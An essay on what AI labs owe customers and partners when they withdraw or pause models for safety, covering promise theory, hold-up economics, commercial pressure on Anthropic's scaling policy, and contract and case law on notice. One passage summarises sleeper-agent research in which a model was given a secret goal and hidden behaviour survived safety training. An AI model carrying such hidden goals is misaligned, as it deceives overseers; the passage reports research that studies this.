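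Philosophers also disagree about whether a broken assurance wrongs someone who loses nothing by it. Scanlon thinks it can. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, thinks the person must have suffered a loss. Suppose a lab breaks a promise of notice to two customers, and one loses nothing because it has a second supplier ready and moves its work within an hour. On Thomson's view, only the other customer would have a complaint. On Scanlon's, both would, though the one that lost nothing could hardly ask for much more than an apology.

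Whichever view is right, the lab owes the apology to the affected customers. Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, observes that a bystander can disapprove of a broken promise, but only the person who received the promise can forgive the breach. A lab may win public praise for a safety measure and still owe something to a customer whose notice it cut short.

Scanlon's own theory gives mission-first defenders a good reply. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains that a speaker can avoid the duty by qualifying the expectation, for example by saying "I may change my mind". Labs have done this in their warnings to investors, and their terms of service may do the same for customers.

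This argument defeats any claim that a model must stay available. It is less persuasive against a claim to advance notice, because labs also create expectations by what they do. When labs retire old models on published dates and name replacements, customers reasonably expect similar treatment when there is time for it, and a line in the terms of service about withdrawal gives them no reason to expect otherwise.

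Klein and colleagues discussed the same reply in the case of franchises, where the brand owner can often end an agreement at short notice. They thought it "certainly incomplete" merely to point out that franchisees had signed knowing this, since that leaves open what stops the brand owner from abusing the power once franchisees have paid for their equipment.

The legal scholar Ian Macneil, who developed the theory of relational contracts, argued that in a long relationship the written terms are only an outline, and the parties fill in the rest through trust and shared understandings. Klein and colleagues cite earlier research by Stewart Macaulay that supports this view, which found that business firms mostly relied on informal understandings and very rarely on legal sanctions.

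A bank's engineers might meet a lab's engineers every week and plan their products around models the lab has shown them in advance. Under Macneil's theory, the bank has a strong claim to early warning of a withdrawal. A two-person company that has an online account and has never spoken to anyone at the lab has a much weaker claim, even though it may be the one that a sudden withdrawal ruins. Courts also protect some kinds of reliance, but moral claims can go further than legal ones.

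### The people behind the partner

Customers, patients or a public service often depend on a partner. If a hospital's scheduling software stops, a patient may miss an operation. She never read a charter, accepted any terms or chose the model, so the argument from consent does not apply to her. She could not have arranged a backup either, since she probably does not know that the software uses AI.

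Her claim rests on people's duty to avoid harming others carelessly, not on a promise. A lab that knows hospitals use its model can foresee the harm a sudden shutdown might cause. Her claim also fits the lab's mission better than a claim about lost revenue, because the lab's stated reason for withdrawing the model is to protect people from harm.

Still, either choice could harm patients. If attackers are using the model to break into hospital networks, leaving it on to protect one hospital's scheduling could force several other hospitals to close. The lab might block only the dangerous use, or restrict the model to hospitals it has verified. It won't always have time to do either, and it can choose such a measure only if it found out before the emergency which customers run critical services.

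### When warning does harm

Advance notice can leak. If a lab tells 500 customers that it will close a security hole on Friday, an attacker may hear about it on Wednesday. Partners that sell rival models could also use the news to win clients.

Labs can make a warning less useful to attackers by leaving out details. Customers need to know when the model will stop, what to use in its place and how to save their work, but they seldom need to know how somebody could misuse the model. If even the date would help an attacker, the lab can tell everyone at the moment it acts. Telling competing partners at the same time also prevents one of them from using early notice against the others.

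Notice also gives partners time to lobby, and a supplier that controls a lab's computing capacity can put pressure on the lab. The lab can wait to announce a decision until it has made it, then refuse to reconsider, but that may not stop a determined supplier. Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent such pressure either. After OpenAI's board surprised Microsoft by removing Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, soon pressed for changes to OpenAI's governance. He said in an interview, quoted by Confino, that "surprises are bad."

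The law firm Foley & Lardner criticised OpenAI's board for not thinking through how investors and employees would react. It argued that because the board had no clear plan for explaining its decision, investors and employees filled the gap with "fear, uncertainty, and doubt". The board said little and its decision did not hold, though a fuller explanation might not have saved it.

Delay is the most serious of these objections, and for some withdrawals it is decisive. In the reseller example, notice lets the reseller make an investment with an average profit of 6. The lab has a 40% chance of having to honour the notice. If leaving the model running during the notice period did more than 15 of harm, the average harm would exceed the reseller's average profit. Counting other resellers and their clients would raise that limit, but a model actively helping attackers could do more harm than that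 within hours.

### Who can protect themselves

Large partners need less help than they tend to suggest. They can use several labs, keep spare capacity and demand a lower price for accepting the risk of interruption, as investors can when they buy shares. A cloud company that negotiated a discount because a lab might pause has already been compensated if the lab does pause.

This is a good reason to expect large partners to rely mainly on what they negotiated. It doesn't apply to small customers, because much of the cost of a backup is the same for a business of any size. In the table, the reseller pays 20 to keep a second model ready. The backup saves it 40 in the 40% of cases where the lab withdraws the first model, so it is worth only 16 on average.

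Suppose a reseller ten times larger spends 1,000, expects 1,500 and could save 400 with the same backup, which still costs about 20. The backup is worth 160 on average, so the large firm buys it and makes an average profit of 40, while the small firm stays out of the market. In practice, a larger business would pay somewhat more for its backup, but rarely ten times more.

Even when partners can afford to protect themselves, it may be wasteful for all of them to do so. Klein and colleagues warned that firms afraid of a hold-up would pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise want, and would avoid investments specific to one partner so as not to be "locked in". If a lab could spare 1,000 customers that expense by giving them two weeks' warning and a tested replacement model, it would be strange to make each of them prepare alone.

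Some customers could switch easily but haven't made the effort. A firm that uses a model to draft a monthly newsletter can survive a week without it, so its claim to a long notice period is weak. A firm that runs an emergency phone line has a stronger claim, but it also has a stronger duty to its own users to keep a backup, and a lack of warning from the lab would not excuse it for not having one.

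### Why the argument stops short of a veto

The losses partners suffer from sudden decisions justify notice where it is safe, help moving to another model, and an honest account of why the lab acted. Each reduces the damage and leaves the decision with the lab. Help and an explanation matter most when the lab could not give warning, since a customer can still recover its data and move its work after the model is gone.

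A veto would create a new hold-up problem, with the lab as the victim. Klein and colleagues use the case of General Motors and Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies, to describe how this can happen. In 1919 Fisher needed to invest in new equipment to make closed metal bodies, and General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. The agreement protected Fisher from a demand for lower prices, but it also left General Motors without an alternative supplier.

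To prevent abuse, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6% and sent disputes to arbitration. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. General Motors came to think the price far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to the car factories. By 1924 General Motors found the arrangement intolerable, and in 1926 it completed a merger with Fisher. The economist Ronald Coase later disputed that Fisher had held General Motors up at all, but the contract shows how a clause that protects one side's investment can expose the other.

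A partner with a veto over safety decisions would have even more power than Fisher had. Suppose withdrawing a model would cost a reseller 100 and prevent 1,000 in harm to the public. The reseller could demand 500 for its consent, and a lab that cared about the public would have good reason to pay. Twenty resellers with the same veto could together demand far more than the withdrawal was worth, and the model would keep running while they bargained.

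## Whether commercial success pays for safety or weakens it

Labs depend on their partners' money, so partners can influence safety decisions even without a veto. People disagree about how this dependence affects safety. If revenue pays for safety, a lab that looks after its customers is also serving its mission. But if revenue weakens safety, every large contract gives the lab another reason to release a model it should hold back, and the public needs protection from outside the lab.

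### Why a careful lab might need to make money

OpenAI argued in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology changed society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A year later, it opened itself to investors, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff.

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they kept this part of its thinking when they left. Vox's 2023 article on the company, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, shows why Anthropic's researchers wanted an advanced model to work on. Evan Hubinger was building a version of Claude with a public goal, such as being helpful, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether the usual training, in which people rate a model's answers, would remove the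 deception. A much weaker model could hardly have kept up the deception in the first place. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues reported that standard safety training had failed to remove hidden behaviour they had planted in their models, and that the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

Amodei (2026) makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that slowing down in 2023 to study AI's risks would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, and he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

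This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to advanced models. It also supports selling those models, but only because they cost so much to train. A government could pay for the research instead, although it is hard to picture a public grant on the scale of the $107 billion Anthropic raised in November.

Anthropic also wants to influence other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and explains how it works in hiring. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate with several offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks the candidate to tell the other companies why. Once a few people have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

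A bigger company can put more pressure on other labs. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Amodei hoped Anthropic's growth would help him steer the industry, though he admits that a lab at the front also speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic gave investors much the same account. In a letter quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, its founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization" founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic describes a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* finds this pitch paradoxical, because Anthropic says it must make AI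 more powerful to make it safer, but also that more powerful AI is more likely to behave in unexpected or dangerous ways.

### What customers will pay for

Amodei's claim that businesses want models they can control is partly true. A bank will not keep using a model that invents figures or leaks its clients' details, so a lab that fixes those faults can expect to earn more. But the bank loses little if the same model helps a stranger design a biological weapon, so it has much less reason to pay for protection against that and might prefer a cheaper model without it.

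Customers also care a great deal about how capable a model is. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage, and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Its third-quarter revenue fits this description, rising 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, which was slow by Anthropic's standards. The likely reason, thezvi thinks, was that customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He may be wrong, and he mentions claims that demand is seasonal, but nobody seems to have suggested that growth slowed because the models were unsafe.

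So sales can pay for safety research in general and for the kinds of safety that customers notice, but they are a poor guide to how much a lab should spend on preventing harm to everyone else.

### How money could weaken a promise

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman. In May 2024, they wrote in *The Economist* that they had once been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's unusual structure, but had concluded from experience that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to regulate the industry, but warned against rules that would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

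Commercial pressure can weaken a lab's safety promises even if nobody decides to be reckless. For example, a lab might get a borderline result in a safety test when a rival is about to release a similar model. Customers may leave if the lab waits, so its managers reconsider whether the test was too strict. Each decision like this may be defensible, yet the lab ends up accepting risks it would have refused a year earlier.

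Anthropic faced this kind of pressure in the days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to a press feature shared on Readwise, competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The people judging the test results would have known that a delay might hurt the company commercially, though the timing does not prove that anyone relaxed a test.

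Investors can pressure a lab without speaking to it. After Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for slower development, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in market value in two days because traders feared that labs would buy fewer chips, Hindustan Times reports. Prices recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not cut investment. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

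Amodei agrees with much of this analysis. Quartz reports that in an earlier essay he described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", and in his September essay he blames commercial incentives for the risk of a "race to the bottom". That essay also links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that AI company employees published in July.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, labs in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, but would take the other two steps only with others. Amodei reasoned that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

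That leaves open who should write the rules. Amodei argued that companies should set voluntary standards while legislators caught up, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him about commercial incentives but draws the opposite conclusion, noting that Amodei's own company was winning the race he described. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, complained that the labs were writing their own auditing standards instead of asking for more government oversight.

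By November Amodei was asking for legislation. His proposals, reported in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), include compulsory risk assessments and government-approved audits. Officials could stop a lab from training or releasing a model that posed unacceptable risks. A lab would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

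### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was a small company with few large customers. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 would cover riskier models, including those that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe.

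Anthropic pledged to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", a condition that depended on its own models and safeguards. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival, but not for ordinary competition.

The policy did influence other companies. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* acknowledges that other leading labs soon published their own policies, as Amodei's "race to the top" would predict.

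Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 to say that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, since its own model would then add little to the overall risk.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Releasing the more dangerous model with stronger safeguards kept the company's central promise. But Anthropic did not keep a smaller promise in its 2023 policy to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, including the "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model was getting close. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and later added that the current version did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete responded that these were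 less detailed than the original promise, and that Anthropic had explained the change only in a marked-up PDF.

In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the pledge with published goals. Anthropic also promised regular reports on its models' risks, but it would no longer commit to stopping if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind only Anthropic while competitors raced ahead. The company also cited unclear test results and a lack of government action, and said that one company could hardly meet the strictest safeguards alone.

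Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode took a harsher view. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes his complaint that version 3 of Anthropic's policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot show that the risk is under control. He made that complaint in October 2026, so nothing Anthropic had done in the eight months since version 3.0 had satisfied him. He also objected to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy. California law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and Calvin considers this one weaker than the policy, with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally.

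The history supports the critics on one important point. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic widened an exception in its policy from an emergency involving a reckless rival to close competition in general. The company said competition was a main reason for the last change. Anthropic might have rewritten the policy anyway because its tests were unclear, but that alone would not explain why it added a condition about who is ahead.

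It is less certain that money from customers and investors was to blame, because a charity with no revenue could also argue that stopping alone would do no good if others carried on. Money did make the problem worse by giving every lab the means and a reason to move faster.

The new condition is also least useful when competition is fiercest. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, cites Amodei's view that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose a lab is two months ahead and finds a problem that will take five months to fix. It could pause for two months to work on the problem without falling behind, but after that the argument for version 3.0 would favour continuing development. A lab that wanted to be free to pause for longer would first have to race to extend its lead.

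Anthropic has sometimes defended that race. Calvin's list includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei wrote in his second essay that the race to the top still works for a lab that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If he is right, falling to second would reduce Anthropic's influence but not end it, which weakens the argument against pausing unilaterally.

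In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model, although its policy did not appear to require it. It had just listed its shares, so it had plenty of money and was probably under strong commercial pressure. The critics have to explain this delay, which supports the view that a successful company can afford to be careful. But the delay was short, and Anthropic chose it without having to meet any published condition.

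Under Anthropic's 2023 pledge, a supplier could try to estimate from the stated conditions when a pause might come. Version 3.0 makes a long pause less likely while competition is close, which suits suppliers and investors. But such a pause is also harder to predict, because it depends on how Anthropic judges its position in the race.

### What the available figures show

Anthropic has published one direct measure of its safety effort. In September it said that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research during a sample week in July, Hindustan Times reports. In the draft prospectus it called this work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but did not say how much it spends on it.

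One week may not be typical, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety work. The figure also doesn't count people's work. Interviewing biologists or checking a security system may use very little computing power, while one large experiment can use a great deal. A lab could also devote 20% of its computing power to safety research and still release a model against its researchers' advice.

Even an accurate percentage would not show whether growth helps safety. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on research computing, including $6 million for safety. If sales let it triple the budget and the safety share stays the same, it will spend $18 million on safety and $282 million on everything else. Safety researchers will have three times as much to work with, as supporters of growth would expect, but they may also have to understand models that are improving much faster. Whether they are better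 off depends on how much safety work each advance requires, and nobody has a reliable measure of that.

Staff numbers add a little evidence. Mynavi News reports that in the months before the November essay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. A further 100 would be roughly 2% of the company's staff, which was about 5,300 at the end of September. Moving employees matters more than hiring the same number would, because it also takes people away from making the models more capable.

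Amodei also says, as evidence, that Anthropic has often "given up revenue" or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In a reply to Calvin, he listed examples including delaying a model called Mythos, filtering requests about biology very strictly, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and his dispute with the US Department of War. Thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Nobody can check how much revenue Anthropic gave up, because nobody knows what it would have earned otherwise.

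Anthropic has far more money than it did when it made its first pledge. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi, which could pay for a long delay. But The Business Times puts its spending commitments over the coming years at more than $500 billion. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing, so the contracts that keep it at the frontier also limit how long it can comfortably delay.

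### Disagreement about slowing down

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September proposal. President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

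Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI had acted alone in August, when it said that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its safety standards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. These examples partly support Zuckerberg, because they show that single companies sometimes wait, but they don't show that a company would keep waiting while a rival took its customers, which is the situation that worried Amodei.

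Some critics think Dario Amodei's plan is far too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi argues that Anthropic's "race to the top" also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

Others distrust the people who would enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but did not explain who would control the regulators. He and Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, suspect that strict rules or a reputation for safety would help the largest labs shut out smaller rivals. Toner and McCauley, who wanted regulation, had warned of the same danger two years earlier.

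Partners have interests on both sides of this argument. A rule that binds every lab makes a safety delay less costly for a lab's investors, because customers cannot move to a less careful competitor. But if only two or three labs can afford to follow the rules, a hospital software firm will have fewer backup suppliers, and the same rule may force all of them to withdraw their models at once.

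## What notice contracts and laws require

A hospital software firm that loses access to a lab's model overnight will look first at its contract with the lab. If it signed up online, it probably accepted the lab's standard terms, which may give it more warning of a price rise than of losing the model. Larger customers can negotiate better terms. General contract law covers a few of the issues that contracts leave out, and the new AI safety statutes mostly require labs to inform regulators.

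### The standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that connect their software to Claude. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Anthropic can also suspend all or part of the service at once if it sees a risk to its services or an attack on them, if the customer breaks the rules, if the law forbids the service or makes it much more expensive to provide, or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off. It promises "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension, though not necessarily in advance, and accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

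None of these grounds mentions danger to the public. Suppose a Claude model is helping strangers break into hospital networks, while Anthropic's systems are secure and the customer has done nothing wrong. Anthropic could argue that the misuse is a risk to its services, but the customer could answer that that phrase concerns the security of the service itself.

Anthropic could also argue that it never promised anyone a particular model. The agreement lets the customer use "the Services", which Anthropic supplies "as available" and without any warranty that they will run uninterrupted. If the other Claude models still work, Anthropic can say that it has kept the agreement. The customer's best reply is that Anthropic has suspended a "portion" of the service without having any of the listed reasons to do so.

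OpenAI promised more in its Services Agreement of May 2025. It agreed to provide its services for the whole period on the customer's order form, and it has no general right to end the agreement early for convenience. It may suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the rules, or to prevent or stop a "Security Emergency". It must try to keep the suspension narrow and to warn the customer first, unless there is good reason not to give a warning.

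The wording matters for a safety withdrawal. An older version of OpenAI's *Business terms* let the company suspend or end service over a "credible risk of harm" to any third party, which clearly covers the hospitals. "Security Emergency" fits an attack on OpenAI's systems more easily than a model that helps a stranger make a weapon. OpenAI has since revised the agreement again, effective January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. A summary in ConductAtlas's *OpenAI Business Terms* lists "necessity to prevent harm" as one ground for suspension. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI could defend a safety withdrawal more easily under the later wording.

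| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement, May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab ends the whole contract | 30 days' notice, for any reason | Mainly for a serious breach that the customer fails to fix within 30 days, or if it becomes insolvent |
| Lab retires one model | No period in the terms; 60 days in separate documentation as of 2025 | No fixed period in the main clauses; OpenAI publishes a date for each model |
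| Immediate suspension | Risk to the services, rule-breaking, legal or cost reasons, loss of a supplier | Legal reasons, rule-breaking, "Security Emergency" |
| Refund or credit after a safety suspension | None promised | None promised; fees are generally non-refundable |
| Limit on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
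| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with similar exceptions |
| Change to published prices | 30 days' notice | 14 days' notice |

OpenAI promises a refund in one similar situation. If somebody claims that a service infringes their intellectual property, and OpenAI cannot fix the problem at a reasonable cost, it may end the agreement and refund what the customer prepaid for unused services. It made no such promise for a model it withdraws as dangerous.

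A customer with a complaint must normally take it to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. Anthropic requires 45 days of informal talks first, and OpenAI requires 60. Anthropic then sends most customers to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, and European ones to Dublin. A hospital cannot wait that long to get its scheduling software back, but Anthropic's terms let either side ask a court for an urgent order. Anthropic's terms also bar customers from bringing class actions, so a thousand firms with the same complaint would each need to bring their own case, and for many of them the case would cost more than they had lost.

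### Ordinary retirements

Labs usually announce the retirement of models in their technical documentation. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI gave about three months' notice, from April to July 2025, before retiring a preview of GPT-4.5. In March 2023 it had given users of its early Codex coding models only three days' notice.

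Codex was a beta service, which OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override its main agreement in a conflict, still give no assurance that a beta or preview service will be available or uninterrupted. A lab can thus remain free to withdraw a new model by calling it a preview. This is fair for a firm that is experimenting with the model, but a poor arrangement if the firm's clients already depend on it.

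Cloud companies set their own notice periods. In 2025 Microsoft's documentation promised Azure customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a generally available OpenAI model, and 30 days for a preview. Amazon allowed six months between marking a model as "legacy" on its Bedrock service and switching it off. These periods suit planned retirements. If Anthropic decided to withdraw a model immediately, Amazon could give customers the full six months only if its contract with Anthropic let it keep serving the model.

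A cloud customer may also have trouble finding out which company owes it anything. Under the terms that Anthropic (2024) published that March, a business that used Claude through Google's Vertex service contracted with Anthropic for the model. Any minimum spending the business had promised Google was in a separate contract, and losing Claude would not by itself have reduced that commitment.

### What negotiated contracts show

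Large partners rarely rely on standard terms, and outsiders see only parts of the contracts they negotiate instead. US securities rules require a listed company to file its most important contracts, but let it redact terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors, as long as it marks the omissions. Companies often redact prices, capacity and technical commitments. Public accounts of Anthropic's prospectus therefore focus on how much it owes each supplier and until when. They contain little about how many days' notice a supplier would get before a training pause, or whether a pause would change the payment schedule.

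In an October 2025 filing, the chipmaker AMD reported that it had given OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI bought up to six gigawatts' worth of AMD chips and AMD's share price rose. If OpenAI slows its purchases, for safety or any other reason, it has to wait for the shares. This gives AMD some protection from delay without having to prove that anyone broke a promise, though AMD could still be left with booked factory capacity for chips that have no buyer.

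Two disputes over coding tools show how much difference a negotiated notice clause can make. The labs acted mainly for commercial reasons, but the customers faced the same problem as in a safety withdrawal, because they had built a product on a model they were about to lose.

Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025. The website AI Hackers quotes Windsurf's complaint that Anthropic "cut off nearly all of our first-party capacity" for its Claude 3 models, with less than a week's notice. AI Hackers is a weak source, but Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said much the same publicly at the time. Windsurf had to ask users to connect with access they had bought directly from Anthropic. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that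 Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

Neither reason was an emergency. Anthropic had known of the possible takeover for weeks because the press had reported it, and chip shortages do not usually develop in five days. Windsurf's contract is not public, so Anthropic may have been within its rights. But a month's warning would have hurt Anthropic far less than the short notice hurt Windsurf.

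Cursor, a rival coding tool, got more notice. SpaceX, which by then included Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced on August 28 that the lab would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed end date of November 12. OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also mentioned its greater responsibility for how customers would use its coming model, Astra, so safety was at least part of the stated reason.

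OpenAI had negotiated a limited period in which it could cancel if Cursor changed owners. It said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed, which came to 76 days. It would supply no new models during that time. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that Cursor could choose an earlier end date. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that developers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor if they paid OpenAI directly.

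Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that the companies were talking and that Cursor had long treated OpenAI as neutral infrastructure, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*. He also said OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). Truell had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but if his figure is right, Cursor was in much less danger than a firm that depends on one lab.

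OpenAI never carried out the cut. On November 12 it extended access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the deal widens access to Astra and adds protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. The companies did not disclose the price or, according to Clubic, any details of the protections. Clubic also reports TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to sell it computing capacity, but nobody has confirmed them.

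The 76 days gave both companies time to find a solution that kept developers' tools working, and also gave SpaceX time to bargain. The extra time did no obvious harm here, because the models were not hurting anyone while the companies talked.

### When a contract leaves the decision to the lab

California law governs Anthropic's standard contracts outside Europe. Like most US law, it adds a duty of good faith to every contract. If an agreement leaves a decision to one side, that side must decide honestly and without trying to deprive the other side of what it bargained for.

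The duty of good faith does not usually override clear contract terms. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), a tenant asked to sublet its offices at a profit, and the landlord responded by ending the lease so it could deal with the new tenant itself. The California Supreme Court found no breach of good faith because the lease expressly permitted this. A lab with a clear contractual right to suspend a dangerous model would have the same defense.

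A lab would face more legal risk if it gave a false reason for suspending a partner's access. The film director Sondra Locke had an agreement under which Warner Bros. would consider her proposals and could reject any it did not like. She had evidence that the studio had decided never to work with her, whatever she proposed. In *Locke v. Warner Bros.* (1997), a California appeals court let her case go to trial because the studio could reject a film for honest creative reasons but could not merely pretend to consider it. By the same reasoning, a lab that suspended a competitor's access "for security" when it had found no security problem would risk losing in court, even under a broadly worded clause.

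### Promises outside the contract

A customer may also have relied on something the lab said outside the contract. Under promissory estoppel, courts can enforce a clear promise that a person reasonably relied on to their detriment, even if that person gave nothing in return. If an account manager writes that a model will stay available until June, and a start-up spends $200,000 on that basis, the start-up has a reasonable claim. A remark at a conference that the lab "supports its developers" is too vague to count as a clear promise.

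The remedy may be small. In *Kajima/Ray Wilson v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), a public body promised a contract to the lowest qualified bidder and then gave it to someone else. The California Supreme Court allowed the disappointed bidder to claim the cost of preparing its bid, but not its lost profit. The start-up might similarly recover some of its $200,000 but little more.

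Labs have also drafted their terms to guard against claims based on past practice. Anthropic, for example, disclaims implied warranties that might arise from "course of dealing or performance", meaning how it has treated customers in the past. A customer would therefore struggle to claim a legal right to the usual notice just because Anthropic has always given it, though the customer could perhaps rely on the published 60-day promise.

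### Why a voluntary pause rarely excuses a lab

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control, such as a war or an earthquake, stops it from performing. Courts tend to read these clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets* (1987), the operators of a roller-skating rink in New York could no longer get the liability insurance that their lease required, because insurers had become reluctant to offer it. The state's highest court held that this problem was neither listed in the clause nor similar to the events that were. The parties could also have foreseen the problem and dealt with it in the lease.

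A lab that pauses for safety also faces the difficulty that it chose to pause. In *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a Canadian company ran five trawlers, one of them hired. Each needed a government licence, and the minister granted only three. The company gave these to other boats, then argued that it need not pay for the hired one because it could not legally fish. The Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from Canada, rejected this argument because the company itself had chosen to leave the hired boat without a licence. If a lab were short of safe computing capacity and gave what it had to its own research, the customers it cut off would see its position as rather similar.

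Without a force majeure clause, a lab might plead impracticability. Courts can excuse a party if an unexpected event, for which it was not at fault, makes performance far harder than either side had assumed. Labs' own safety policies and risk warnings weaken this argument because they make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

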